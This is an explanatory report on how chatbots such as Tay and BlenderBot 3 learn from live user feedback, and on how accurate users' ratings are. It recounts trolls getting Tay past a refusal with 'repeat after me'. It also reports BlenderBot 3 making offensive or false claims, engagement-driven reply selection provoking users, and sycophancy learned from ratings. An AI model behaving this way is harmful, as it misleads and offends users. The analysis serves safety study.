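# Learning chatbot safety from live user feedback

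## What does it mean for a chatbot to learn from its users?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Its developer can improve it with live feedback, which consists of users' messages, their ratings of its replies, their comments, and what they do next. The older method is to pay crowdworkers to chat with the system or label messages under instructions. Live feedback is explicit when a user deliberately gives a judgement, for instance by tapping a thumbs up, and implicit when the developer infers the judgement from behaviour, as when a user rephrases a question that the bot has just failed to answer.

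Anyone can join a public chat, including people who want the bot to misbehave. Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in 2022 largely to study this problem, and Meta's papers are the fullest public record of it. Readers need some knowledge of how developers train these systems to follow the papers.

### How developers train a language model

Most chatbots today run on a language model, a program that computes how probable each next word is, given the text so far. *TayAndYou*, an essay on the site Smerity.com, gives the example of "once upon a", where the likely next word is "time". A model writes a reply by choosing one word (strictly a token, which may be a piece of a word), adding it to the text, and then choosing the next.

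The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training sets their values. The developer runs real text through the model and compares each prediction with the word that came next. This comparison gives a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad. The loss is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct word. It is about 0.1 if $p$ was 0.9, and about 4.6 if $p$ was 0.01. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over a vast amount of text. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true or decent, so a model that trains on insults gets better at predicting insults.

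The first and largest round of training is pre-training, on text from books, websites and forums. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) started from a model with 175 billion parameters, pre-trained on a corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens that included Reddit discussions. Fine-tuning comes next. It works the same way but uses fewer examples, such as conversations by crowdworkers or questions with good answers, which the developer has chosen to show the behaviour it wants.

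The rest of this report refers to two kinds of helper model, classifiers and reward models. A classifier sorts its input into categories. BlenderBot 3's safety classifier, for example, learned from human-labelled examples to label a dialogue as safe or not safe. A reward model predicts how people would judge a reply, usually as a score. It is trained on replies that people have rated, and can then score millions that nobody has rated. It also reproduces any flaws in the original ratings.

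### How a rating becomes a training example

When a user taps thumbs up, the system logs the conversation up to that point, the bot's reply, and the label "good". This doesn't change the chatbot by itself. The developer has several options for what to do with the record.

The most direct method is imitation. The developer fine-tunes the model on replies that users liked, which makes those replies more probable in the same contexts. Ordinary fine-tuning can only make a text more likely, so a reply that got a thumbs down needs different handling. The developer can drop it or use it as a negative example, a reply the model should not produce in that context. The developer can also use both kinds of rating to train a reward model. When in use, the chatbot then drafts several replies and shows the user the one that the reward model scores highest. Written comments carry more information than a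 thumbs up or down. If a user types what the chatbot should have answered, the developer can train the model to give that answer.

Developers can also train a chatbot to imitate its users instead of learning from their ratings. Shuster and colleagues point out that this works where both sides of a conversation play similar roles, and report that it brought large gains in LIGHT, a text-adventure game in which people and bots both speak as characters. It fails for an assistant because a bot that imitated its users would give them orders, which they do not want.

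### Why developers want live feedback

Crowdworkers can label carefully when they have good instructions. But Shuster and colleagues argue that paid collection does not scale and gathers the wrong conversations. In their view, the researchers who write the instructions decide what people talk about, and those topics are unlikely to match the public's interests, which also change over time. On a public website, users choose the topics, and the developer pays to run the service but not for each label.

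Live feedback also identifies the current model's own mistakes. A thumbs down marks a particular answer as a failure, while a fixed set of example conversations shows what good replies look like in general. Meta's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3*, says the ratings were meant to keep the model from repeating its mistakes.

When Meta launched the bot, its best evidence that feedback helped came from crowdworkers its researchers had asked to act like users. Shuster and colleagues report that evaluators judged 33.2% of replies from the earlier BlenderBot 2 to be good. After training on feedback, the figure was between 36.1% and 47.0%, depending on the kind of feedback and the method. Feedback on small models also helped improve a much larger one, so old feedback can still be useful after the developer replaces the model. These gains are real, but the raters were paid and had instructions.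 Shuster and colleagues acknowledge that members of the public may not care enough to give useful feedback, and that some will be hostile.

### Updating during conversation and retraining in batches

"Learning from users" can refer to two different procedures. In online updating, the developer updates the model's parameters while the service is running, so one user's message can change the replies another user gets an hour later. In batch training, the parameters stay fixed while logs accumulate, perhaps for months. The developer then filters the logs, trains a new version on them, tests it, and decides whether to release it.

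BlenderBot 3 learns in batches, although its publicity could suggest otherwise. The paper's full title says that the agent "continually" learns, but a footnote to that word explains that training happens in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". This matters for safety because developers have time to look for hostile data before training on each batch, and they can go back to an older version of the model. Online updating leaves little time for either. If bad data gets past the filter, though, its effects still reach every user of the next release.

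A bot can also seem to learn without any training. The model's input includes the earlier part of the conversation, so if a user gives her name in the first message, the bot may use it in the tenth. BlenderBot 3 also kept written notes that it could look up later, without changing its parameters. If a user mentioned a black cat, for example, it might store the note "I have a black cat".

### What happened to Tay

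The usual cautionary tale about chatbots that learn from users is Tay, which Microsoft built to imitate the speech of 18- to 24-year-old Americans. Microsoft opened it to the public on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Tay sent over 96,000 tweets in 16 hours. Some of them praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took the bot offline.

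There is little evidence for the popular account that Tay learned racism from Twitter in a day, which would make it a case of online updating gone wrong. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* states as fact that the abuse was "absorbed into Tay's AI as part of her learning process".

Microsoft's own account does not settle the matter. Its *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. The company apologised for missing the vulnerability, but did not name it or say that the attack had changed the model. An earlier company statement, which The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reproduces, is compatible with almost any mechanism: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate".

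Reporters established that Tay would repeat a sentence if a user told it "repeat after me", which a bot could do without learning anything. The Verge searched through Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were produced this way. BuzzFeed News describes a user who tried to get Tay to make an anti-Semitic remark. Tay refused, but made the remark when the user started the repeating game.

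Some offensive tweets came without such a command, and the argument that Tay learned from its users rests on these. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reports that the bot sent its reporter an obscene reply after some mild teasing. But a model can produce such sentences from its original training data. OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quotes the bot's About page, which called anonymised public data its "primary data source" and said that the team had cleaned and filtered it. *TayAndYou* argues that the cleaning failed. It traces one witty reply to an identical one from a month earlier, claims that many of the notorious tweets were near-exact repeats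 of old ones, and suggests that Tay may have done no online learning at all. Its author had no inside knowledge either, and admits to speculating about the model.

On the other side, Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) quotes Dennis Mortensen, the head of another chatbot company, who inferred from Microsoft's earlier work in China that the system had fed its own conversations back into itself. People also cited Microsoft's slogan that Tay gets smarter the more you chat with it, but this is poor evidence that one user's abuse changed the replies to another, because the slogan was about user profiles. Wired gives the full sentence, which ends "so the experience can be more personalized for you", and CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reports that Tay could keep a simple profile of a user, with details such as nickname and favourite food.

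To show that Tay learned the abuse, someone would have to find phrases that Tay had never produced before trolls supplied them, and that it later produced unprompted for other people. None of these accounts offers such a comparison. Tay may have learned from users live, but nobody outside Microsoft has shown that it did. The Tay case does show that organised hostile users can arrive within hours of a launch, and Shuster and colleagues cite it only for that.

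### The message, the reply and the rating

A logged exchange has three parts: what the user wrote, what the bot replied, and how the user judged the reply. Any one of these can be bad while the other two are fine, so a developer has to check each separately.

Suppose a user writes, "Listen, you stupid tin can, how long does cooked rice keep?" The chatbot replies that it keeps for three or four days in the fridge if it went in soon after cooking, and the user gives the answer a thumbs up. A chatbot trained to imitate its users would pick up the insult. A developer could avoid that by discarding every exchange that contains abuse, but would then lose a correct answer with a correct rating.

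He calms down and writes, "Mine has been on the counter since yesterday morning. Can I still eat it?" The bot replies, "Sure, just reheat it until it's steaming." This is dangerous, because bacteria in warm rice can leave a toxin that survives reheating. He knows this and taps thumbs down. This time only the bot's reply is bad, not his message. A system that trains on all its past replies would become more likely to give the advice again, while one that uses the rating has a valuable negative example.

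Finally he asks, "So I have to throw the whole pot away?" The bot says yes and explains about the toxin. He had been looking forward to the rice, so he taps thumbs down. His message is polite and the reply is correct, so only the rating is wrong. A system that trusted the rating would learn not to give the warning.

In principle, a safety classifier can help with the first two exchanges because they contain text to classify. BlenderBot 3 ran one on both users' messages and its own draft replies. A classifier trained on insults would probably miss the advice about rice, though, because catching it requires some knowledge of food hygiene. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down contains no text, so the developer can only test it against other evidence, such as a second opinion on the reply or the same person's ratings of other replies.

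### Why people give misleading ratings

Three kinds of user could have given the correct warning a thumbs down, and the log would look the same for each. A hostile user knows the reply is good and marks it bad to damage the system. A careless user hits the wrong icon or never reads the reply. A sincere user, like the man in the example, reads the reply, dislikes it, and reports his dislike accurately. Sincere users can also approve of bad replies, as when a user who did not know about the toxin thanked the bot for telling him to reheat the rice.

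Carelessness is the mildest problem, provided that it is random. Suppose attentive users would approve of reply A 90% of the time and of reply B 30% of the time, and a fifth of all ratings then flip by accident. The recorded approval is 74% for A and 38% for B. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 36, but A still ranks higher, and with enough ratings the developer will see that. In general, if a share $q$ of attentive users approves and a share $e$ of ratings flips, the recorded approval is $e + q(1-2e)$, which keeps replies in the right order as long as $e$ is below one half. Real carelessness is not always random, since someone who taps thumbs up on everything makes errors in only one direction.

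Averaging over more ratings does not reliably remove the errors of hostile users, because they choose their errors and a small group can all attack the same kind of reply. But a person who gives one false label tends to give more, so Shuster and colleagues set out to use the pattern across each person's messages, which can expose what a single rating would hide. Their study uses "trolls" for both malicious and unengaged users, which is reasonable for filtering because the developer wants to remove labels from both.

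That scheme sorts mislabelled examples into malicious and accidental ones, and sincere approval of a harmful reply fits neither category. The user who liked the advice to reheat his rice may rate hundreds of other replies correctly, so his record gives no reason to discard this rating. If most people share his mistake, collecting more ratings only makes the wrong answer look better supported. Training on such ratings can also teach a model to please people rather than tell them the truth or serve their interests, which researchers call sycophancy.

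## How did people treat BlenderBot 3, and how accurate were their ratings?

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public on 5 August 2022, on a website that only adults in the United States could use. Visitors talked in English with the 175-billion-parameter model. Before the launch, Meta had recruited a small group of early users through advertisements and tested both that model and a 3-billion-parameter version with them.

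The first page described the research and asked visitors to accept the terms. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022), users had to tick a box acknowledging that the bot was for research and entertainment only and was likely to make untrue or offensive statements. They also agreed to report such statements and "not to intentionally trigger the bot" into making them, but many deliberately provoked it anyway.

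The terms barred users from sharing personal information such as names and phone numbers, and they let Meta release conversations to other researchers after removing identifying details. A box on the chat page, ticked by default, was labelled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research", and Meta's published data exclude users who unticked it. A permanent banner warned that the model had problems and said that feedback could improve it.

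Each bot message had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon. A thumbs down opened a menu of five reasons: off topic or ignoring the user, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam or advertising, and other. After the user picked one, the bot gave a stock apology and sometimes asked what it could have done better, which the user could answer in free text. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed the thumbs and the reasons, but not the free text, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. The paper also introduces BlenderBot 3x, the successor that Meta trained on these data.

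### How a message passed through the safety layers

Shuster and colleagues trained the safety classifier on comments from Wikipedia and on crowdworkers' dialogues. The classifier assessed each user message together with the conversation so far, because even "yes" can be offensive, depending on the question it answers. A keyword list flagged particular words, and separate checks detected topics such as self-harm and covid, for which Meta had written fixed replies.

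If these checks flagged the user's message as unsafe, the bot changed the subject instead of answering. Otherwise, the language model drafted a reply, and the system checked it before displaying it. If the system flagged the draft, the bot changed the subject instead of showing it. Users could report any offensive replies that still got through.

Meta had trained BlenderBot 2 itself to avoid unsafe replies. Shuster and colleagues preferred a separate classifier for BlenderBot 3 because their tests suggested it was safer and kept the conversation just as engaging. They still trained the new model on dialogues that show how to recover gracefully after someone objects to an offensive remark.

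When BlenderBot 3 changes the subject to avoid a sensitive topic, a user who raised that topic sincerely can fairly mark the reply "off topic" even though the safety system worked as designed. Shuster and colleagues acknowledge in the launch announcement that such replies can seem off topic. A developer who trained on these complaints without checking them would be training the bot to be less cautious.

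### The first weekend

BlenderBot 3 still gave offensive replies, and reporters had examples within days. It told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Donald Trump was still president and "always will be". Bloomberg reports that the bot said it was "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy. Thorbecke (2022), in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, reports that the bot described itself to CNN as "alive" and "human". Its opinions also changed between conversations, and it approved of Joe Biden in one but supported Bernie Sanders in another. Meyer (2022), in *It is painful to see some of these offensive responses*, collected its opinions of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which ranged from "great and a very smart man" to "a bad person".

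The reports show that such replies occurred, but not how often, because people are more likely to share shocking conversations than dull ones. In *Meta stands by its occasionally racist chatbot*, an Input writer kept the promise not to provoke the bot and found the chats tame and a little stilted.

BlenderBot 3 learned only in batches, so it had not picked up these views from its new users. The replies must have come from its earlier training, web pages it had searched, or the conversation itself. Bloomberg, however, recalls Tay and introduces chatbots as software that learns from the public.

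Meta kept the site open. On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who ran its fundamental AI research, wrote a note that Meta added to the launch announcement. She called the offensive replies painful to see, but argued that researchers need public demonstrations to build robust systems. She wrote that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations and that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's responses as inappropriate. Meyer thought her case for public testing was fair, but worried that a bot tested only on Americans would be parochial.

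The 0.11% figure is low, but it is based on complaints, as was the earlier figure of 0.16%, which the original announcement presented as the result of Meta's "most stringent safety test". If most users who see an offensive reply don't report it, the true rate could be many times higher. Meta later collected the data needed to check this.

### How many people rated anything

Xu and colleagues analysed the 227,637 conversations that users who shared their data had with the bot between its launch and 17 November 2022. These contain about 5.2 million messages, 2.46 million from people and 2.76 million from the bot. The paper also reports over 353,000 conversations, 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback, but these totals are for the full collection that Meta released to other researchers, which continues past November.

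In that set, 31% of users gave at least one rating, but only 19% of conversations contain any, and those average two or three. Users liked about 2.3% of the bot's messages and disliked about 2.2%. Most dislikes were for nonsensical or off-topic replies, and fewer than one in twenty were for inappropriate ones.

One reason users don't give feedback is that rating interrupts the conversation. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) had 40 paid participants think aloud while chatting with the same bot for 10 to 20 minutes, then interviewed them. The participants rated their willingness to give feedback at around 4 on a 5-point scale. But one explained, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it", and would not evaluate the bot until afterwards at the earliest. Behrooz and colleagues think that the more absorbing a conversation is, the less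 likely the user is to stop and rate it. If they are right, ratings over-represent moments when the conversation had already become dull. The evidence is thin, since it relies on what 40 people said about themselves while being observed.

### Standard and adversarial conversations

To see how hostile users differed from the rest, Xu and colleagues sorted the conversations using the safety classifier from Meta's deployment. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. They classed 60,128 conversations as adversarial, or 26% of the total. The paper rounds this to 30% and at one point refers to 30% of participants, but the figure is a share of conversations, and one person can have several.

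The rule is crude, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the split is "relatively arbitrary". In a conversation of average length, 23 messages, two flagged messages were enough to classify it as adversarial. In a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, one was enough, so a single false alarm could put a polite user in the adversarial group. The classifier could also miss abuse, and they later found that it performed much worse on messages from the deployment than on the kinds of text it had been trained on.

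The researchers then hired crowdworkers to judge about 13,000 messages from both sides of the conversations. Three people labelled each message good or bad, giving a reason if it was bad, and the majority decided. The crowdworkers judged 75.4% of users' messages good in standard conversations, against 45.5% in adversarial ones. The gap was much smaller for the bot's messages, with 85.5% judged good in standard conversations and 77.2% in adversarial ones.

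Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter cut-offs, which put more conversations in the adversarial group:

| Conversation is adversarial if the classifier flagged | Adversarial share of conversations | Good user messages, standard / adversarial | Good bot messages, standard / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 5% of messages | 26% | 75.4% / 45.5% | 85.5% / 77.2% |
| more than 2% of messages | 42% | 79.6% / 52.5% | 87.3% / 78.2% |
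| more than 1% of messages | 47% | 80.7% / 55.2% | 87.8% / 79.0% |

The size of the adversarial group depends heavily on the cut-off, so "30% of users were hostile" is not a reliable finding. The difference between the groups is more consistent. At every cut-off, users' messages were at least 25 percentage points worse in adversarial conversations, while the bot's were about 8 or 9 points worse.

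Users' bad messages were not necessarily hostile. Across all conversations, crowdworkers faulted 10.7% of users' messages for ignoring what the bot had just said and 10.3% for being inappropriate. People who ignore a bot may just be bored with it. Inappropriate messages are a better sign of hostility, and they made up 23.0% of users' messages in adversarial conversations and 4.8% in standard ones.

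The bot's own inappropriate messages followed the same pattern at much lower rates, 2.4% in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in standard ones. Xu and colleagues infer that most of its unsafe messages came in response to users who goaded it or were abusive themselves. Multiplying each rate by the number of bot messages in the group gives about 19,000 inappropriate messages in adversarial conversations and 12,000 in standard ones, so most did appear in adversarial conversations, as the inference would suggest. But nearly two-fifths appeared in conversations where the classifier had flagged little or nothing, so hostile users can't be the whole explanation.

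### How often crowdworkers agreed with the ratings

Xu and colleagues also gave crowdworkers messages that users had already rated. The crowdworkers again decided by majority whether each one was good:

| User's rating of the bot's message | Number of messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down: other | 5,195 | 70.5% |
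| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |

The crowdworkers labelled all of the "inappropriate" messages and a sample of every other kind. Users' ratings were informative, but dislikes were more informative than likes. Most replies were good anyway, and liked replies were only 7 percentage points more likely to be good than unrated ones. Crowdworkers judged 17.5% of unrated replies bad, compared with about 51% of disliked ones, weighting each reason for disliking by how often users gave it. They thought the other half of the disliked replies were fine.

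That could mean that users were lying, or that they and the crowdworkers honestly disagreed. If lying were the main cause, agreement should collapse in adversarial conversations, but it doesn't. Crowdworkers judged 50.0% of the replies marked inappropriate to be good in adversarial conversations, against 44.0% in standard ones. When Xu and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 2%, the gap shrank to about 2 points, and at 1% it vanished. For replies marked off topic or nonsensical, crowdworkers agreed with users slightly more often in adversarial conversations, partly because the bot's replies were worse there. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in these conversations may be genuine, which seems right, since people who enjoy insulting a chatbot can still tell when it stops making sense.

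Likes are more suspect, because they matched crowdworkers' judgments less closely in adversarial conversations than in standard ones. In standard conversations, crowdworkers approved of 91.7% of liked replies and 84.8% of unrated ones, a difference of about 7 points. In adversarial conversations, they approved of 80.9% and 76.6%, a difference of about 4 points. A few users may have been rewarding the bot for misbehaving, but the effect is small.

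The 45.8% also looks worse than it is because inappropriate replies are rare, so even a very low rate of mistaken reports can make up a large share of the total. It amounts to about 1,040 reports that the crowdworkers rejected. Over the same period the bot sent roughly 2.3 million good messages, so users wrongly reported about one good message in 2,200. Accidental taps and ordinary differences of taste could produce that many.

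Crowdworkers can be wrong too. They read the exchange as outsiders, while the user knows what he meant and may see that the answer missed it. The measured agreement between users and crowdworkers also depends on how the researchers combine the crowdworkers' votes. In an earlier test with the 3-billion-parameter version, Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. That test counted a reply as disliked if one crowdworker out of three disliked it, while Xu and colleagues required two.

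The difference in rules can greatly change the agreement rate. Suppose a user dislikes a reply, and each of three crowdworkers independently has a 40% chance of disliking it too. Under the first rule, the crowdworkers agree with the user if at least one of them dislikes the reply, which has a probability of $1-0.6^3 = 0.784$. Under the second, at least two must dislike it, and the probability falls to $3(0.4)^2(0.6)+0.4^3 = 0.352$. The two studies also used different users and different mixes of models, so the fall in agreement from one study to the other is not evidence that the public rated less honestly after the launch.

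Ordinary disagreement probably accounts for most of the gap between users and crowdworkers. These totals combine everyone's ratings, so they can't rule out a minority of saboteurs. Finding saboteurs requires checking each user's record.

### How many inappropriate replies went unreported

Accuracy is only half of what a developer needs from user reports. The other half is coverage, the share of bad replies that anyone reports at all. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate. Applied to all 2,762,243 bot messages, this gives

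$$0.011 \times 2{,}762{,}243 \approx 30{,}400.$$

Users marked 2,272 messages as inappropriate. Even if every one of those reports had been correct, they would have covered only 7.5% of all inappropriate replies. Crowdworkers judged 54.2% of the reported messages, or about 1,230, bad for any reason, so users correctly marked at most 4% of the inappropriate replies. The true rate of inappropriate replies was about ten times the 0.11% that Pineau had cited.

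The estimate is rough. Apparently only about 6,200 of the messages in the crowdworkers' sample came from the bot, so the 1.1% is based on around 70 inappropriate replies. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 23,000 to 38,000. The calculation also assumes that the sample was typical of all the bot's messages and that the crowdworkers' idea of "inappropriate" is the right one. The number of reports is uncertain too. A percentage elsewhere in the paper implies about 2,780, which would raise coverage to 9%, or to 12% if the true total was at the bottom of the range. Nobody knows what happened in the conversations that users chose not to share. Even allowing for these uncertainties, the reports are not a good measure of how often the bot misbehaved.

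Users were less likely to report an inappropriate message in adversarial conversations than in standard ones. They marked 0.104% of the bot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.099% in standard ones, but crowdworkers judged inappropriate messages to be four times as common in the adversarial conversations. User reports covered at most about 17% of inappropriate messages in standard conversations and 4% in adversarial ones. This makes sense, because people who are trying to make a chatbot say something vile have no reason to complain when it does. A developer who looked only at the reports would have concluded that the bot was equally safe with both groups.

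A developer can't assume that an unrated reply is acceptable. User reports can supply examples of failures to learn from, but to measure how often failures happen, someone has to label a sample of all the replies, including unrated ones.

### How publicity and design changed users' behaviour

The amount of hostility in these data is partly due to how Meta launched the bot. Xu and colleagues observed that early users, who came through advertisements before the press coverage, had far fewer adversarial conversations. They set off the safety classifier less often and talked less about divisive politics and Meta. After the launch, many people wanted to discuss those subjects. Newspaper stories about the bot insulting Meta probably attracted people who wanted to see it happen again.

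Other figures on early users don't clearly support the claim that press attention made users more hostile. Using the same majority rule, Shuster and colleagues found that crowdworkers judged 69% of early users' messages good, barely more than the 66.3% for the public after launch. They also classed 42% of the bad messages as rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all messages, compared with 10.3% after launch. The samples may not match, and a few very abusive people can distort a small one, but the claim itself rests on a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment.

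Xu and colleagues also think that a site's design affects how people behave on it. They point to the game LIGHT, which scored players on how well they played their characters. Most players there behaved well and rarely mentioned that they were talking to a bot. BlenderBot 3 was also supposed to play a human character, but its website presented it as a research demonstration, which they suspect may have exposed it to more hostile users.

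They add that giving the bot a friendly face can encourage friendly conversation, citing the interface study. In that study, Behrooz and colleagues showed a simple drawn face to half of their 40 participants. Those who saw the face rated the bot's emotional awareness at 3.5 out of 5, against 2.5 for the rest, the only clear difference among 13 measures. These participants also found the chat somewhat more engaging, at 3.8 against 3.2. The study measured what participants thought of the bot and its features but not how politely they spoke to it, so it gives little direct evidence that a friendly face makes hostile users kinder.

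## What can a system learn from users who give no rating?

BlenderBot 3's users rated fewer than one in twenty of its messages. Ratings seem to be even rarer on commercial assistants. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give a thumbs up or down. Search engines make up for a similar shortage by counting clicks, but a chat window gives people little to click on, so the main evidence is the user's next message.

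A developer can use a user's next message in two ways. They can treat it as a sample of good conversation and train the model to write similar messages, or they can use it to judge the chatbot's preceding reply.

### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) combined the two in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*. Their "self-feeding chatbot" collects its own training examples while it talks. It made small talk with crowdworkers whom the researchers had asked to chat naturally.

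The researchers first trained the chatbot on conversations between people. They also trained it to estimate whether the person it was talking to was satisfied, using crowdworkers' ratings of its replies from 1 to 5. They counted 1 as dissatisfied and 3 to 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to make the two groups more distinct. The estimate uses the user's reaction as well as the bot's reply, which makes the task much easier. A program can recognise "What are you talking about?" as a complaint even if it could not tell that its own reply was bad.

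At each turn, the program computed a satisfaction score between 0 and 1 from its last reply and the user's response. If the score was above 0.5, it saved the user's response as an example of what to say in that context and continued the conversation. If the score was lower, it wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?", saved the answer as a feedback example, and asked for a new topic. The researchers periodically retrained the model on everything it had saved.

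In a sample of 200 answers to that question, 53% were lines the bot could have used word for word. Others were instructions, such as "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is". Hancock and colleagues trained the model to predict these answers, without cleaning them up, as a second task alongside ordinary conversation. They expected skill at one task to carry over to the other.

In the test, the model had to pick the real human reply out of 20 candidates, where guessing would score 5%. A model trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation scored 30.3%, and adding 60,000 saved user responses and 60,000 feedback examples raised this to 39.7%. With 131,000 human examples at the start, the gain was much smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%. About 20,000 feedback examples helped as much as 60,000 saved user responses, probably because each feedback example addressed a mistake.

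After training on 1,000 examples, the satisfaction estimate caught 84% of the bot's mistakes, and 84% of the replies it flagged were mistakes. The researchers also tried asking for help whenever the model was unsure what to say. This caught nearly every mistake, but only 39% of the replies it flagged were mistakes. Training the bot on its own replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, even when the researchers kept only replies that seemed to have satisfied the user.

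These scores measure how well the model recognises human conversation, not whether its replies are true or safe. The users were paid and had little reason to sabotage the bot. If the bot asked a troll what it should have said, the troll's answer would go straight into the training data.

### Why imitation worked in a fantasy game

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, tested whether a bot could learn by imitating unpaid members of the public who played the game LIGHT. In each round, a player and a bot exchanged six lines apiece, in character, in a medieval setting. The researchers assumed that an engaged player would respond sensibly even to a bad line from the bot, so they trained on the players' lines as correct answers and used the bot's lines only as context. The players' lines were suitable examples because the bot might later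 have to play the same kinds of characters.

The team trained the bot in three rounds. The first used only crowdworkers' role-play, the second added 50,982 examples from players, and the third added 180,010 more. On unseen conversations from the game, accuracy at picking the right line out of 20 rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then 87.6%. In a separate comparison, a model trained on players' lines scored 86.1%, while one trained on the bot's own lines scored 74.0%. Adding players' lines also made people more likely to start another round of the game, by 1.3 percentage points. The team paid for advertisements but not for the players' time, and each line cost about a fifth as much as one from a crowdworker.

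The players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as the crowdworkers and "hug" 3.7 times as often, and a model trained on the players' lines would learn to do the same. This matters little in a fantasy game, and the deployed bot could only choose from lines that the researchers had already checked for offensive language. LIGHT therefore does not show that imitation is safe for a model that writes its own lines.

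The same method fails for an assistant. If it tells a user which bus goes to the airport and the user writes, "How often does it run?", a model trained on that reply would learn to respond to bus information with a question. Hancock and colleagues doubted that users' ordinary turns would be useful when the user and the bot have different roles. They expected answers to "What should I have said instead?" to remain useful, because those answers are lines written for the bot. The developer has to treat any other user message as a judgment of the bot's previous reply.

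### Which reactions count as approval?

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried several crude rules for judging replies without ratings, using 3.1 million bot messages that Meta had released from the BlenderBot deployment. Under the simplest rule, a reply counted as good if the user wrote anything back. Another rule required the user's next message to have at least 5 words, or 20 in a stricter version. The rest required a message of at least 5 words in which existing sentiment and emotion classifiers detected a particular mood.

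The user's reaction comes too late to help the bot choose a reply, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict the reaction from the conversation so far and the reply. The 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot then drafted 20 replies, and the program picked the one the classifier scored highest.

Crowdworkers compared these replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, with five people judging each comparison. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, labelled replies as controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons a method won minus the percentage it lost.

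| Program picks the reply most likely to get | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary BlenderBot replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| any response | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| a response of 5 or more words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| a response of 20 or more words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 or more words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 or more words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
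| 5 or more words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Picking replies that keep people talking made the bot more controversial and did not improve it. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been provoking users into responding. It became less controversial when replies were picked because people respond to them happily, and crowdworkers liked the results.

The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for improvement. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per method. In that case, the joy rule cut controversial replies from 34 to 17, which is unlikely to be chance. The "any response" rule raised them from 34 to 49, which is borderline statistically, and the rise in unfriendly replies from 18 to 25 could easily be chance. The 20-word rule did not increase controversial replies, so the paper's general warning about length holds mainly for its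 simplest measure.

Still, a developer who looked only at overall preference would have chosen the 20-word rule, which had the largest lead with crowdworkers but also tied for the most unfriendly replies. The joy rule may also have a hidden drawback. Pang and colleagues point out that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious conversations, such as one about injustice or a bad day.

### Finding complaints in conversations with assistants

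BlenderBot's users were mostly passing the time, but people usually ask an assistant for something specific, and if they don't get it they often explain what was wrong. Researchers can study this in two large public collections of conversations. WildChat's come from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M's come from a site where people compare models.

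In 2024, Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend prompted a language model to find feedback in the LMSYS conversations. They distinguished praise from four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. They then trained models towards replies that users had praised and away from those they had complained about. WildFeedback, also from 2024, built pairs of better and worse replies from WildChat. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) lists several successors, including WildFB, which grades users' satisfaction on a scale.

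In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled by hand every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. They found that more than half of the later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the feedback in these conversations, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

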